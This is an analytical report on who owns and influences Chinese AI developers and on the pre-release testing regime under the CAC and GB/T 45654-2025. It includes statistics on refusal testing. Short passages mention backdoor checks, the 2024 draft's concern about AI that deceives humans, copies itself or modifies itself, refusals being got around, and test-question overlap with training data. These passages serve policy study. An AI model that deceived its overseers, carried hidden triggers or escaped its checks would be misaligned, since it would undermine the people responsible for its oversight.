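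WireScreen reports no state holding in MiniMax. The company's parent is listed, so the shareholder register covers the whole group, and a large government stake would be hard to miss. A state fund could still hold a small stake bought on the market. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6% in WireScreen's August records.

A state shareholder's votes could matter most at Zhipu. Liang has nearly all the votes at DeepSeek, and Yan Junjie had a clear majority at MiniMax when it listed. Yang's 51.8% would carry ordinary decisions at Moonshot's Beijing company if votes there follow shares. Zhipu's founding group holds less than a third. The government bodies and Tsinghua together hold 8.4% of Zhipu, which might tip a close vote, so this stake could bring more influence than the larger 18.1% state holding in Moonshot. No account of such a vote has come to light.

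### What investors can ask for

Investors in a young company usually bargain for rights as well as equity, which may include regular information, a board seat, or a veto over some decisions. An investor with industrial aims might also care which chips the company buys or where it lists its shares.

Information is the best-documented of these. DeepSeek's June investors got priority access to financial information, but participants in the October round received little material about the company, according to 杨. Citic Securities, which was also an investor by November, may see more than most. In September it was already examining DeepSeek's affairs to prepare for a share listing, and a broker learns a great deal about a company through that work rather than through its shares.

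IT之家 reported that the June investors were unlikely to get board seats. The national fund's known privileges are that it holds its shares directly, can vote them and is free to sell them. It has no reported board seat or veto, which makes its position weaker than that of the CAC-linked shareholder at Weibo. Shareholder agreements are private, however, so state investors in StepFun or Moonshot may have unpublished rights.

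The evidence suggests that state shareholders have not driven DeepSeek's choice of chips. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Cheng that state investors bring access to computing power and data as well as money, and cited DeepSeek's reported move to Huawei's Ascend chips as an example of how capital could reduce dependence on foreign hardware. But he said this in May, before any state fund had bought a share in DeepSeek, and American export controls already gave the company a strong reason to move. DeepSeek also doubled the size of its October round partly because Nvidia servers had become more expensive, which suggests that state investors were willing to finance a company that still wanted American chips.

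DeepSeek plans to list on Shanghai's STAR Market. The government would rather have its leading AI companies list under Chinese securities law than in New York, but no source shows that a shareholder asked for a mainland listing. In June, the exchange had made Shanghai more attractive by opening the STAR Market to promising AI developers that don't yet have much revenue, 投资界 noted. WireScreen attributes StepFun's decision to dismantle its offshore structure to regulatory pressure.

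Regulators can also decide whose money a developer accepts. In late April, Fortune reported, China's top economic planning body told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to take American capital without government clearance. It could give the same instruction to three companies with very different owners, whereas an ordinary shareholder would have had to persuade the board.

### Does the money bring control?

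State investors might influence an AI developer even without voting rights, because the developer depends on them. DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026 and earned 475 million yuan in revenue, according to figures cited in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026). A company with that gap needs investors who will fund it again. Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018, so a founder who offends one public fund may worry about how the others will react. China Mobile and China Telecom also run large data centers and sell to hundreds of millions of customers, so a founder might listen to them as suppliers and partners even if they have no vote.

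This argument is weaker for DeepSeek than for most, because DeepSeek has had more bargaining power than its investors. In June, many state institutions and insurers couldn't get into the round, a person following the deal told 投资界. In October, most investors who asked for better terms were told there was no room to negotiate, and DeepSeek turned down at least one would-be backer after seeing its name on a list. The state companies that did get in accepted the founder's terms and agreed to give him their votes, which suggests that their money did not buy control.

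The two rounds together raised about 156.5 billion yuan for DeepSeek, enough to cover around eight years of infrastructure spending at the January-to-July pace. Spending is growing much too fast for the money to last that long (it was only about 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025), but Liang does not have to please a state investor next year to keep the servers running. StepFun and Moonshot may have less freedom, because neither has raised nearly as much.

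Voting power doesn't fully measure a state investor's influence, because the investors and the regulators belong to the same party-state. A call from a national fund might worry Liang even though he has hundreds of times as many votes. But the fund's influence would then come from the regulators' power, which also extends to companies with no state shareholder.

Neither WireScreen's study nor the press accounts of DeepSeek's funding rounds describe a state investor asking for a change to a model's answers, a safety test or a release date. The companies' stated plans for the money don't suggest such a request either. DeepSeek wants to spend the proceeds of its listing on computing infrastructure, model research and staff. Zhipu hoped to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, with 12 billion for its foundation models, 2 billion for its model-serving platform and 1 billion for working capital. It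 listed no separate item for safety. Safety spending could come out of the model budget, but there is no sign that an investor made such spending a condition of investing.

The lack of a recorded case is only modest evidence that no state investor has tried. The national fund has been on DeepSeek's shareholder register since July, and China Mobile and the other October investors since November, so there has been little time for a dispute to arise and become public. DeepSeek's planned listing in Shanghai may provide more evidence, because a company selling shares to the public there has to describe its shareholders and their voting arrangements. Any special rights of the national fund would then be much harder to keep private.

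## Communist Party organizations inside technology companies

The Communist Party can have an organization inside a company without owning any of its shares. *From Party Policy to Law* (Zeng, 2026) examines how these organizations work in state-owned companies, where they have a formal role in major decisions. Most Chinese frontier developers are private companies, where the Party organization has much weaker formal powers. Its influence there depends largely on who runs the organization and how much the company's founder wants to please officials.

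### What the law requires

Under Article 30 of the Party's constitution, three full members are enough to form a Party organization (Communist Party of China, 2023, English text). A higher-level Party organization must approve each new one. The Party's trial regulations on branches generally limit a branch to 50 members, so a large company has several branches, usually under a committee.

Almost any AI lab would reach the threshold. The Party has about 100 million members, roughly one in eleven Chinese adults. At that rate a lab with 150 employees would have 13 or 14 members, and probably more, because the Party recruits heavily at universities. But the lab's official count could be lower, since some graduates leave their membership registered with their university or a local employment office.

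Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) supports the Party's rule by requiring a company to provide "necessary conditions" for its Party organization's activities. It does not give the organization a board seat or a veto. The law covers only companies established in mainland China, so it applies to MiniMax's Shanghai business but not to its overseas parent company, whose shares trade in Hong Kong.

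The main legal change since then is the Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 20, 2025. Article 34 gives Party organizations in private companies a "political guidance" role. The phrase appeared in a 2012 Party document on private companies, reproduced by the legal scholar Backer (2013). The 2025 law wrote this internal Party language into national law but did not attach any specific new power to it.

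Article 5 of the same law requires private companies and the people who run them to support the Party's leadership. It has no specific penalty, and a prosecutor would struggle to define a breach. Shanghai's own regulations for private companies include a nearly identical duty (Shanghai Municipality, 2026), which matters for MiniMax and StepFun, both based there.

### State-owned and private companies

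Article 170 of the Company Law gives the Party organization a "leading role" in state-invested companies, where it studies and discusses major business matters. Officials call this "prior discussion" because the Party committee considers a matter before the board or managers formally decide it.

China Telecom, for example, is a state-owned company that trains its own language models. If it treated the release of a new model as a major matter, its Party committee would discuss the plan before the board voted on it. The chairman of a state-owned company is normally also its Party secretary, so the board is unlikely to reject a plan the committee supports.

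The Party constitution gives the Party organization in a private company a narrower job. It carries out Party policy, oversees the company's compliance with the law, and leads the trade union and the Communist Youth League branch. Neither the constitution nor the Company Law requires a private company's managers to bring decisions to the Party organization first.

A guideline issued in May 2025 kept this distinction. Xinhua's *China releases guideline to improve modern corporate systems with Chinese features* (2025) reported that it contains 19 measures and came from the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet. According to the Chinese text in Chongqing Daily (2025), state-owned companies should improve the quality of prior discussion and clarify which matters the Party committee decides. For private companies, it recommends only joint study,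 consultation and "frank talks" between the Party organization and management.

State investment changes these rules only if the state gains control. The Company Law defines state-invested companies as those that the state wholly owns or controls as a shareholder. None of the state holdings in Moonshot, DeepSeek or Zhipu is close to a controlling stake. The national AI fund's investment in DeepSeek therefore did not give DeepSeek's Party members any right to discuss the company's decisions in advance.

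A Party organization in a private company may still have a formal way to give its opinion through the trade union. Article 17 of the Company Law requires a company to ask for its union's opinion before it restructures, decides another major business issue or adopts important internal rules. The Party organization leads the union, and the 2012 document encourages the Party secretary to also chair it. But the company can go ahead even if the union objects.

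A private company can also choose to write a Party role into its charter. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) studied charter amendments by Chinese listed companies from 2015 to 2018, when the Party was pressing state-owned companies to add such provisions. About nine in ten state-owned companies did so, compared with about 6% of private ones. The policy did not apply to private companies, but those with political connections were more likely than others to add the provisions.

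By 2022 the share among listed private companies had risen to almost half. A 2020 instruction may be one reason. In *Opinions on Strengthening the United Front Work of the Private Economy*, the General Office of the CCP Central Committee told the United Front Work Departments, which manage the Party's relations with people outside it, to "guide" private companies towards a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics". However, a charter clause can be purely symbolic, so the increase does not show that Party organizations gained influence to the same extent.

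### Who runs the organization and whom they answer to

Party members in a company normally elect the secretary, who leads the Party organization, and a higher-level Party organization has to approve the result. The 2012 document recommends choosing candidates from the company's key managers and technical staff, but also allows former officials, managers from state-owned companies and military veterans. If the main owner of a large company is the secretary, the company should have a full-time deputy secretary.

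A Party secretary must be a Party member, so few leading AI founders seem able to hold the post. Six of the seven Party members on WireScreen's list of leading figures were officials or laboratory directors. WireScreen may have missed some members, since membership is not always public. Many people did not know that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, was a member until People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, mentioned it in 2018.

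The 2012 document also encourages companies to explore letting the secretary attend important management meetings. The partial English translation that Backer published has the secretary taking part in critical management decisions, but the Chinese text supports only attendance. A secretary who attends still learns about plans early and can object before managers commit to them.

A local Party committee usually supervises a company's Party organization. A business park may have its own committee for the companies in it, and a county or city committee can directly manage the Party organization of a large, influential company. A committee linked to a regulator or trade association can instead supervise the organizations of specialized companies. Under that arrangement, an internet company's Party secretary might report to some of the same officials who supervise the company's content.

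Lower-level Party organizations must report on their work to higher ones and carry out their decisions. They can ask for a decision to be changed, but if the higher level refuses, they must comply and keep their disagreement private. Members also promise to carry out Party decisions and protect Party secrets. In principle, an engineer who is a member could receive an instruction that the company's founder doesn't know about.

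The Party has placed supervision of this work under the Central Society Work Department, created in 2023. MERICS (2025), a research institute in Berlin, describes the department as one of several bodies meant to strengthen the Party's hold on society, and says Xi wants to expand the Party's presence in private companies.

The company pays much of the Party organization's costs, which the 2012 document treats as management expenses deductible from the company's taxable income. The secretary is usually an employee whose salary and promotion depend on the managers. To protect secretaries, the document recommends that a company notify the higher-level Party organization before changing or ending a secretary's employment contract.

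The Party organization also has some influence over the founder. Before giving an entrepreneur an award or a political post, such as a seat in a people's congress, officials are supposed to ask the company's Party organization for its opinion. A founder who wants either has a reason to stay on good terms with the Party secretary, even though the secretary works for the founder.

The effect of a company's Party organization is hard to isolate. Suppose Lantern's Party members elect the head of government affairs as secretary. The district Party committee sends him a notice about a politically sensitive anniversary, and he passes it to the colleagues who maintain the chatbot's filter, who block a few more terms. But the CAC would probably have sent a similar notice to the government affairs office, and he would have passed that one on too.

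### ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and the independent developers

The best-documented case is ByteDance. In April 2018 regulators ordered it to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and short videos. The next day ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologized for products that he said had departed from socialist core values. He promised to strengthen Party-building, build correct values into the company's technology and products, and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

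Zhang's apology connects Party-building to algorithm design, since ByteDance's apps depend on automated recommendations. But he issued it after the regulator's order, and the risk of losing more apps could have led him to make the same product changes without any Party organization. He may have promised Party-building mainly to reassure officials.

ByteDance's Party committee also overlapped with its content management. A 2024 report by the US House Committee on Energy and Commerce identified the Party committee's secretary, Zhang Fuping, as a vice president and the company's editor-in-chief. According to the report, Zhang had pledged that the Party committee would make sure ByteDance's products followed the correct political direction. The House committee had a reason to stress such statements because it was arguing for a law to force the sale of TikTok, but the overlap in jobs is important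 regardless of the House committee's motives.

The editor-in-chief of ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary answered to the CAC and, from 2021, depended on the state-appointed director for the job. An editor-in-chief who was also Party secretary would have answered to the Party as well. If such a person removed a video, an outsider could not tell which of these connections led to the removal.

Tencent's longtime Party secretary, Guo Kaitian, was also a senior vice president whose responsibilities included legal affairs and government relations. Alibaba's longtime secretary, Shao Xiaofeng, was a former police officer who became a senior executive. Both companies gave the post to someone with enough authority to influence management. These appointments also suited the companies, because a person who deals with officials every day can handle Party work as part of the same job.

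Much less is public about the independent developers. DeepSeek, Zhipu and the others very likely have enough Party members to need a Party organization, but this doesn't show who leads it or whether it does more than hold study sessions. The overlap at ByteDance may also be a poor guide to research labs, because ByteDance had thousands of people reviewing content before it had a chatbot. A lab like DeepSeek started with researchers and had no news business for an editor-in-chief to run.

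### What Party organizations change

The share of private companies with a Party organization rose from 6% in 2003 to 21% in 2010 and 73% in 2017, according to Koss (2021), a political scientist who studied Party-building in private business. Officially, about 1.88 million private companies had one in 2017, which implies a total of only 2.6 million private companies. China had more than 20 million registered at the time, so the 73% figure must leave out most of the small ones.

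By 2020, 92% of China's 500 largest private companies had a Party organization. This makes the organizations' effects hard to measure, because few large companies without one are available for comparison. Those companies may also be unusual in other ways.

Several statistical studies nevertheless find differences between private companies with and without Party organizations. Yu and Chen (2021) link the organizations to more charitable giving, and Yan and Xu (2022) link them to better social insurance and employee protection. Other researchers find higher audit quality and more innovation. These are associations. Successful companies are more likely both to treat their staff well and to attract the Party's attention, so some of the difference would exist even if the organizations did nothing.

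The effect on employee protection is probably the most believable of these, because the Party organization leads the union and has an explicit duty to protect workers' interests, which gives it a clear way to affect their insurance. The effect on innovation is harder to explain. A Party organization might help a company get a research grant, but a local government might also encourage Party-building at companies it already considers promising.

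None of these outcomes closely resembles a decision about an AI model. A company could enroll more of its staff in social insurance because of its Party organization and still choose its training data without consulting that organization.

### Direction, ceremony and official favor

People who think Party organizations direct private companies can point to Party discipline, which requires each organization to follow orders from above. Its secretary may be a senior executive who can act on those orders without a board vote, and the lack of a formal veto would then matter little. ByteDance fits this view best because the person responsible for carrying out Party decisions was also in charge of content.

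But many Party organizations do very little. Yan and Huang (2017) found that a significant number were inactive and that some business owners used theirs for their own benefit. The Party requires only modest training for secretaries, at one course and three days a year. Koss, however, found that most private entrepreneurs in one prefecture of Hebei, in northern China, were highly critical of having Party organizations in their companies, which suggests that they saw some burden or interference.

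Companies may also want a Party organization to win favor with officials. Ma and He (2018) argue that entrepreneurs support Party-building to gain protection and benefits such as bank loans, partnerships with state-owned companies and quicker approvals. Politically connected private companies adopted the charter amendments before most others, which is consistent with this argument. A founder with this motive might change the company's behavior to please officials without being instructed by the Party secretary.

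Interviews at four private companies in Guangdong in September 2023, including the internet company NetEase, showed that the role and influence of Party organizations varied considerably. One would expect this variation because the written rules leave the relationship with management mostly to each company. At a private AI developer, a Party organization is probably most useful for passing information between the company and the Party and for showing political loyalty. It could become more important in a crisis, when officials want something done quickly and already have someone they trust inside the company.

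No public evidence yet links a Party organization to a decision about how to train a frontier model, what to test it for or when to release it. ByteDance's promises in 2018 are the closest case, but they concerned recommendation algorithms and human reviewers. Convincing evidence would be, for example, minutes of a meeting at which a Party secretary objected to a release, or a charter clause requiring safety decisions to go to the Party committee first.

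The effects of Party organizations may be easier to detect at state-owned developers such as China Telecom than at DeepSeek or Moonshot. Party committees at state-owned companies are supposed to discuss major matters in advance. State-owned developers face the same content rules as private ones, so if they tested or released their models differently from private companies of similar size and ability, the Party committee would be one plausible reason, though state ownership would be another.

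## What a model must pass before release, and the rules that follow it

State-owned and private developers follow the same procedure before opening a chatbot to the mainland public. The developer tests the model, reports the results and waits for officials to accept them, so the CAC can routinely delay a release.

### The 2023 Interim Measures

The procedure comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "core socialist values", the Party's twelve official values, which include prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. It also bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image, or promotes separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography. Other parts of Article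 4 resemble European rules, requiring providers to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, and try to make their models' answers more accurate.

Article 17 also requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before release if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The phrase comes from older internet rules and refers to services through which people can spread opinions or organize. A general chatbot open to the public almost certainly qualifies.

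Controlling information was a central goal of the draft that the CAC published in April 2023, according to a Carnegie Endowment study (2023). The final text kept that goal but covered less. Teng (2023) reported that it applies only to services available to the public and excludes research and development. A lab can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without any assessment under the Measures. Jeremy Daum, who writes the China Law Translate blog, thought the narrower scope might mean that Beijing believed it was in an AI race and had to stay competitive.

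China has no general AI law above these rules. The national legislature included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

### From the company's own tests to the public register

The provider first tests its training data, model and service, and writes up the results. It then applies through the cyberspace office of its province or city, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) describes. The local office reviews the application before the central CAC completes the filing and adds the service to a public register. In practice, the filing works more like a license than a notification, because the company needs a filing number before it can launch.

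Officials also test the models directly. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were putting batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others, many about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. The CAC does not publish its questions, so a model can pass all of its developer's own tests and still fail the CAC's.

In February 2026 Beijing officials said filing took two months on average, according to GMT8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They credited the one-on-one guidance given to applicants. Beijing had 216 filed models by then, roughly a quarter of the national total. The guidance presumably saves companies time, but it also lets officials ask for changes to a model before making a formal decision, and outsiders would not see those requests.

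A company has an easier route if its app simply calls someone else's filed model through an application programming interface (API). The local office registers the app, and the central CAC does not need to file it. The app must display the model's name and number.

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year. The first ten months of 2026 added 497, more than all of 2025. The pace rose during the year, from 48 new filings in January and February to 133 in September and October. The Cyberspace Administration's notice doesn't include the number of rejected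 applications, so it's hard to tell whether approval has become easier or more companies have applied.

### What the national standard tests

A provider can base its own tests on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated it into English as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" marks it as recommended, so it isn't binding by itself. But its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process, and a provider that ignored it would need another way to convince the CAC.

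The standard grew out of a technical document, TC260-003, that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the final version, along with a research institute of the police ministry. DeepSeek helped write the tests more than a year before a state fund first bought shares in the company.

| What the provider checks | Minimum size | Requirement |
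|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample of no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | Update at least weekly |
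| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The provider has to check each data source twice, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the first sample is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider must not collect from that source, and if more than 5% of the second sample is, it must not train on the data. Suppose Lantern wants to use an overseas Chinese-language forum where 8% of posts criticize the Party in terms that count as illegal. It would have to leave out the whole forum, including the 92% of posts about cooking and football. The rule therefore also removes some acceptable text, though how much depends on how strictly the provider's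 reviewers read each post.

The company then filters all the remaining data and checks samples of the result. It may use foreign data but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard sets no ratio.

The keyword library helps filter training data and check answers. It must have at least 200 keywords for each of eight political and public-order risks and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums account for only 2,500 of the required 10,000 keywords, so the company chooses how to distribute the other 7,500.

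For the 90% test, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from its bank and has people judge the answers. It also checks answers to at least 1,000 questions using keywords or a classification model, which sorts text into categories. The model being tested has to reach 90% on both checks. The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing. Read literally, this means a company can't reach 90% by putting a provider-level filter around a model that gives forbidden answers. It has to train the model itself to give acceptable ones, mainly by fine-tuning it on examples that people have checked.

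The last row of the table matters most for political questions. The provider must write a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse. They must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each topic. A model that refused every question about Chinese history would fail, because it may refuse no more than 5% of the questions sampled from this bank.

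A company can pass both refusal tests by training its model to refuse the most extreme questions and give officially acceptable answers to the rest, so the standard encourages steering as well as refusal. For instance, a model might decline to discuss how to organize a protest but answer a question about the Cultural Revolution in the Party's terms. The standard doesn't require that exact answer, but a company worried about a sensitive topic has little reason to train its model to give a riskier one.

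### The 31 risks

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. The 5% limit on data sources uses the first 29 of them.

| Class | Number | Risks listed |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power; endangering national security, interests or image; separatism and social instability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other illegal content |
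| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or other characteristics |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; unfair competition; other violations |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health; misuse of someone's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honor; privacy; personal information; other rights |
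| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content too unreliable to help the user |

None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability or loss of human control, though some come fairly close. Instructions for a bomb could count as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health, and a refusal bank could well include requests for them. But the reviewer judges whether an answer is acceptable, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much the model could help a determined attacker. A model that refuses 99% of questions about hacking could still be very good at hacking once someone gets around the refusals.

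The standard also has security requirements outside the list. Providers must look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior), audit their code and watch for malicious inputs. These measures mostly protect the model and the service from attackers, and would not show whether the model could carry out a cyberattack itself.

The 2024 forerunner of the 2025 standard told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the possible use of models for malware and biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of this, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. Chinese standards bodies have since planned separate work on loss of control, so the drafters may have meant to cover the subject elsewhere rather than drop it.

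### What a 300-question test can show

Suppose Lantern asks its model 300 questions from the refusal bank. To pass, the model must refuse at least 285. If *p* is the model's true refusal rate, meaning the share it would refuse of a very large pool of similar questions, the chance of passing is the chance of 285 or more refusals:

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=285}^{300}\binom{300}{k}p^k(1-p)^{300-k}$$

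| True refusal rate | Chance of passing with 300 questions | Chance of passing with 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Under 1% | Practically zero |
| 94% | 28% | 1% |
| 95% | 57% | 52% |
| 96% | 85% | Over 99% |

A model that refuses 94% of such questions falls short of the standard but would still pass more than a quarter of the time, while one that refuses 96% meets it but would fail about one time in seven. If Lantern could draw a new sample after a failure, the 94% model would have a 48% chance of passing within two attempts. So 300 questions will catch a poor model but can't reliably separate two models near the pass mark. The standard allows larger samples, and 3,000 questions would almost always give the right result for both of these models.

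The chance of passing changes if the question bank is small, because a sample of 300 then covers most of it. With the minimum of 500 questions, the chance drops to about 17% for a model that would refuse exactly 94% of them and rises to about 95% for one that would refuse 96%. But the test then measures the model's behavior only on 500 questions that the company wrote.

The test has bigger limitations than random error. The standard lists using a bank of risky questions to improve the model as one acceptable training method, and it doesn't require the company to keep separate questions for the final test, so a model might do well because it was trained on the same questions. Passing also gives little information about how the model responds in a long conversation or to someone who deliberately disguises a request. Monthly updates to the question banks should reduce these problems, provided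 the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

Another weakness of the 90% test is that it pools all the risks. If 50 of 2,000 questions concern one kind of discrimination, a model could fail all of them and lose only about 2.5 percentage points. The company would see this if it broke down the results by risk, but the pass mark doesn't require that.

For questions about Tiananmen or Taiwan, these weaknesses probably matter less than they seem to, because a company that knows officials will ask their own questions has good reason to aim well above 95%. Lantern would need a true refusal rate of nearly 97% just to have a 95% chance of passing its own 300-question test. As far as outsiders can tell, officials don't put the same pressure on companies over dangerous capabilities.

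### Enforcement after release

A filed service remains under the CAC's control. The standard requires providers to monitor their models, handle complaints, and repeat their safety assessment after any important update. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that finds illegal content must stop it, report it to the authorities, and correct the problem, for example by training the model further.

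In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The first stage targeted products launched without filing, poor management of training data and missing labels on AI-generated content, among other problems. That June the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal content. The products included apps, agents and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat). With so many products involved, most must have been small, so the campaign is better evidence that the CAC enforces the filing rule than that it was correcting frontier models. AI enforcement continued that autumn, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025).

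### The rules on humanlike AI

In April 2026 the CAC introduced rules on services that imitate human traits and communication for sustained emotional interaction. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reported that the rules exclude customer-service bots and workplace assistants. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* in the Chinese magazine 南风窗 (2026), they bar people under 18 from virtual romantic relationships and require that adults get a reminder every two hours that they are not talking to a human.

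The rules took effect on July 15, and the big platforms withdrew features by then. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Doubao told users its custom agents would go offline on July 15 and that they couldn't view or recover the related data after October 15. Qwen set shutdown dates of July 10 for humanlike and user-created agents and July 15 for its broader agent functions. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its assistant Yuanbao in June. Users protested because they were losing their chat histories.

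The companies seem to have removed more than the rules required. The rules mainly concern emotional relationships, but the companies' apps also let people create tutors and general assistants. Doubao's notice cited only "product function adjustments", but for a company with a huge number of user-made characters, switching them all off is less work than checking which ones fall under the rules. Some platforms may restore the characters. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* describes the suspensions as pending further review, and one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October offers humanlike interaction.

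ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent made the withdrawals within about six weeks of one another, just before a rule that applied to all three. That rule can explain the withdrawals without any request from state directors, even though each company has a CAC-linked shareholder in a subsidiary.

### Export registration

On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and opened a public consultation that ran until November 15. Unlike the CAC's rules, the controls would restrict technology leaving China, regardless of how a model answers.

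According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), the draft restricts a large model if its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, it has more than 2 trillion parameters, or its capability ranks in the global top ten. The draft also restricts models of any size trained on what China classifies as "important data", and bans those trained on "core data".

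These thresholds cover the leading Chinese models. The magazine 南风窗 found that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Ernie 5.0 all exceeded 2 trillion parameters. The newer Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro also exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had only 1.6 trillion parameters, but the magazine placed it in the global top ten.

This draft does cover dangerous capabilities. It would ban the export of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The Chinese government therefore recognizes the cyber risk and has proposed export controls to address it, but the standard for releasing a model in China includes no test for it.

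Exporters' duties began before the list was final. Since October 16, they have had to register before exporting a listed technology, under the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. The exporter must name the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price.

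On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. It added that they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to Stan. The wording suggests permission, but the ministry's announcement describes only a duty to register. The account may have used the phrase loosely, or officials may treat registration as a form of approval, as they do with CAC filing. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' requests for comment.

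DeepSeek, which has state investors, and MiniMax, which has none on record, both registered within a week of the ministry's announcement. So at least in this case, state investment was not a condition for registration.

The final controls could still change. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The October draft is much milder, since it does not restrict online access.

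### Open weights and services abroad

| How a company offers its model | CAC assessment and filing | Export registration if the model is on the draft list |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot or API in mainland China | Yes | No |
| Mainland app that calls a filed model | Local registration only | No |
| New open-weight release | Probably not for the release alone | Yes |
| Weights already public | Probably not for the weights alone | No |
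| Website, app or API for users abroad only | No | No |
| Closed weights on a customer's servers abroad | No | Yes |
| Internal research in China | No | No |

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. The standard describes a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface, and a file of weights on Hugging Face is neither kind of interface. Publishing weights therefore probably does not require filing by itself, though no official statement settles the point. If a Shanghai company downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot on them, the chatbot must go through the CAC's procedure.

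Most online services for foreigners fall outside both sets of rules. The spokesperson told Xinhua that the export controls would not cover access through an API, app, website or software subscription, nor would they cover small versions that run on a user's device. Deploying a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company using its own cloud would get an easier, automatic license. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) concluded that ordinary users abroad were unlikely to lose access, but that developers who license or deploy the models themselves might face extra requirements.

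The draft exempts technology that is already public, and it would automatically license new open-source releases once the final list takes effect. Until then, a company releasing the weights of a listed model for the first time appears to need to register, because an open license permits use abroad. This duty was already in force when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Yuyuan Tantian's October announcement named only DeepSeek and MiniMax, so it is unknown whether Moonshot registered.

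Once the weights are public, Chinese regulators have little control over how people abroad use them. A hosting company in São Paulo can run Kimi K3.1 Pro without keeping a keyword library, filing with the CAC or showing users a reminder every two hours.

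## How compliance is built into a model and the service around it

The hosting company in São Paulo is not subject to China's content rules, but Moonshot may already have trained its model to avoid or reframe certain subjects. Developers can control political content at several points, and most of these controls affect the weights that users download.

Suppose a student in Chengdu asks a Chinese chatbot what the army did to protesters in Beijing in June 1989. The answer she gets depends on choices the developer made long before she asked and on checks that run while she waits.

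| Layer | Possible effect on the student's answer | What developers document | What outsiders have to infer | Present in downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model has read little about the killings, or mostly official accounts | General quality filters | Political filtering | Yes |
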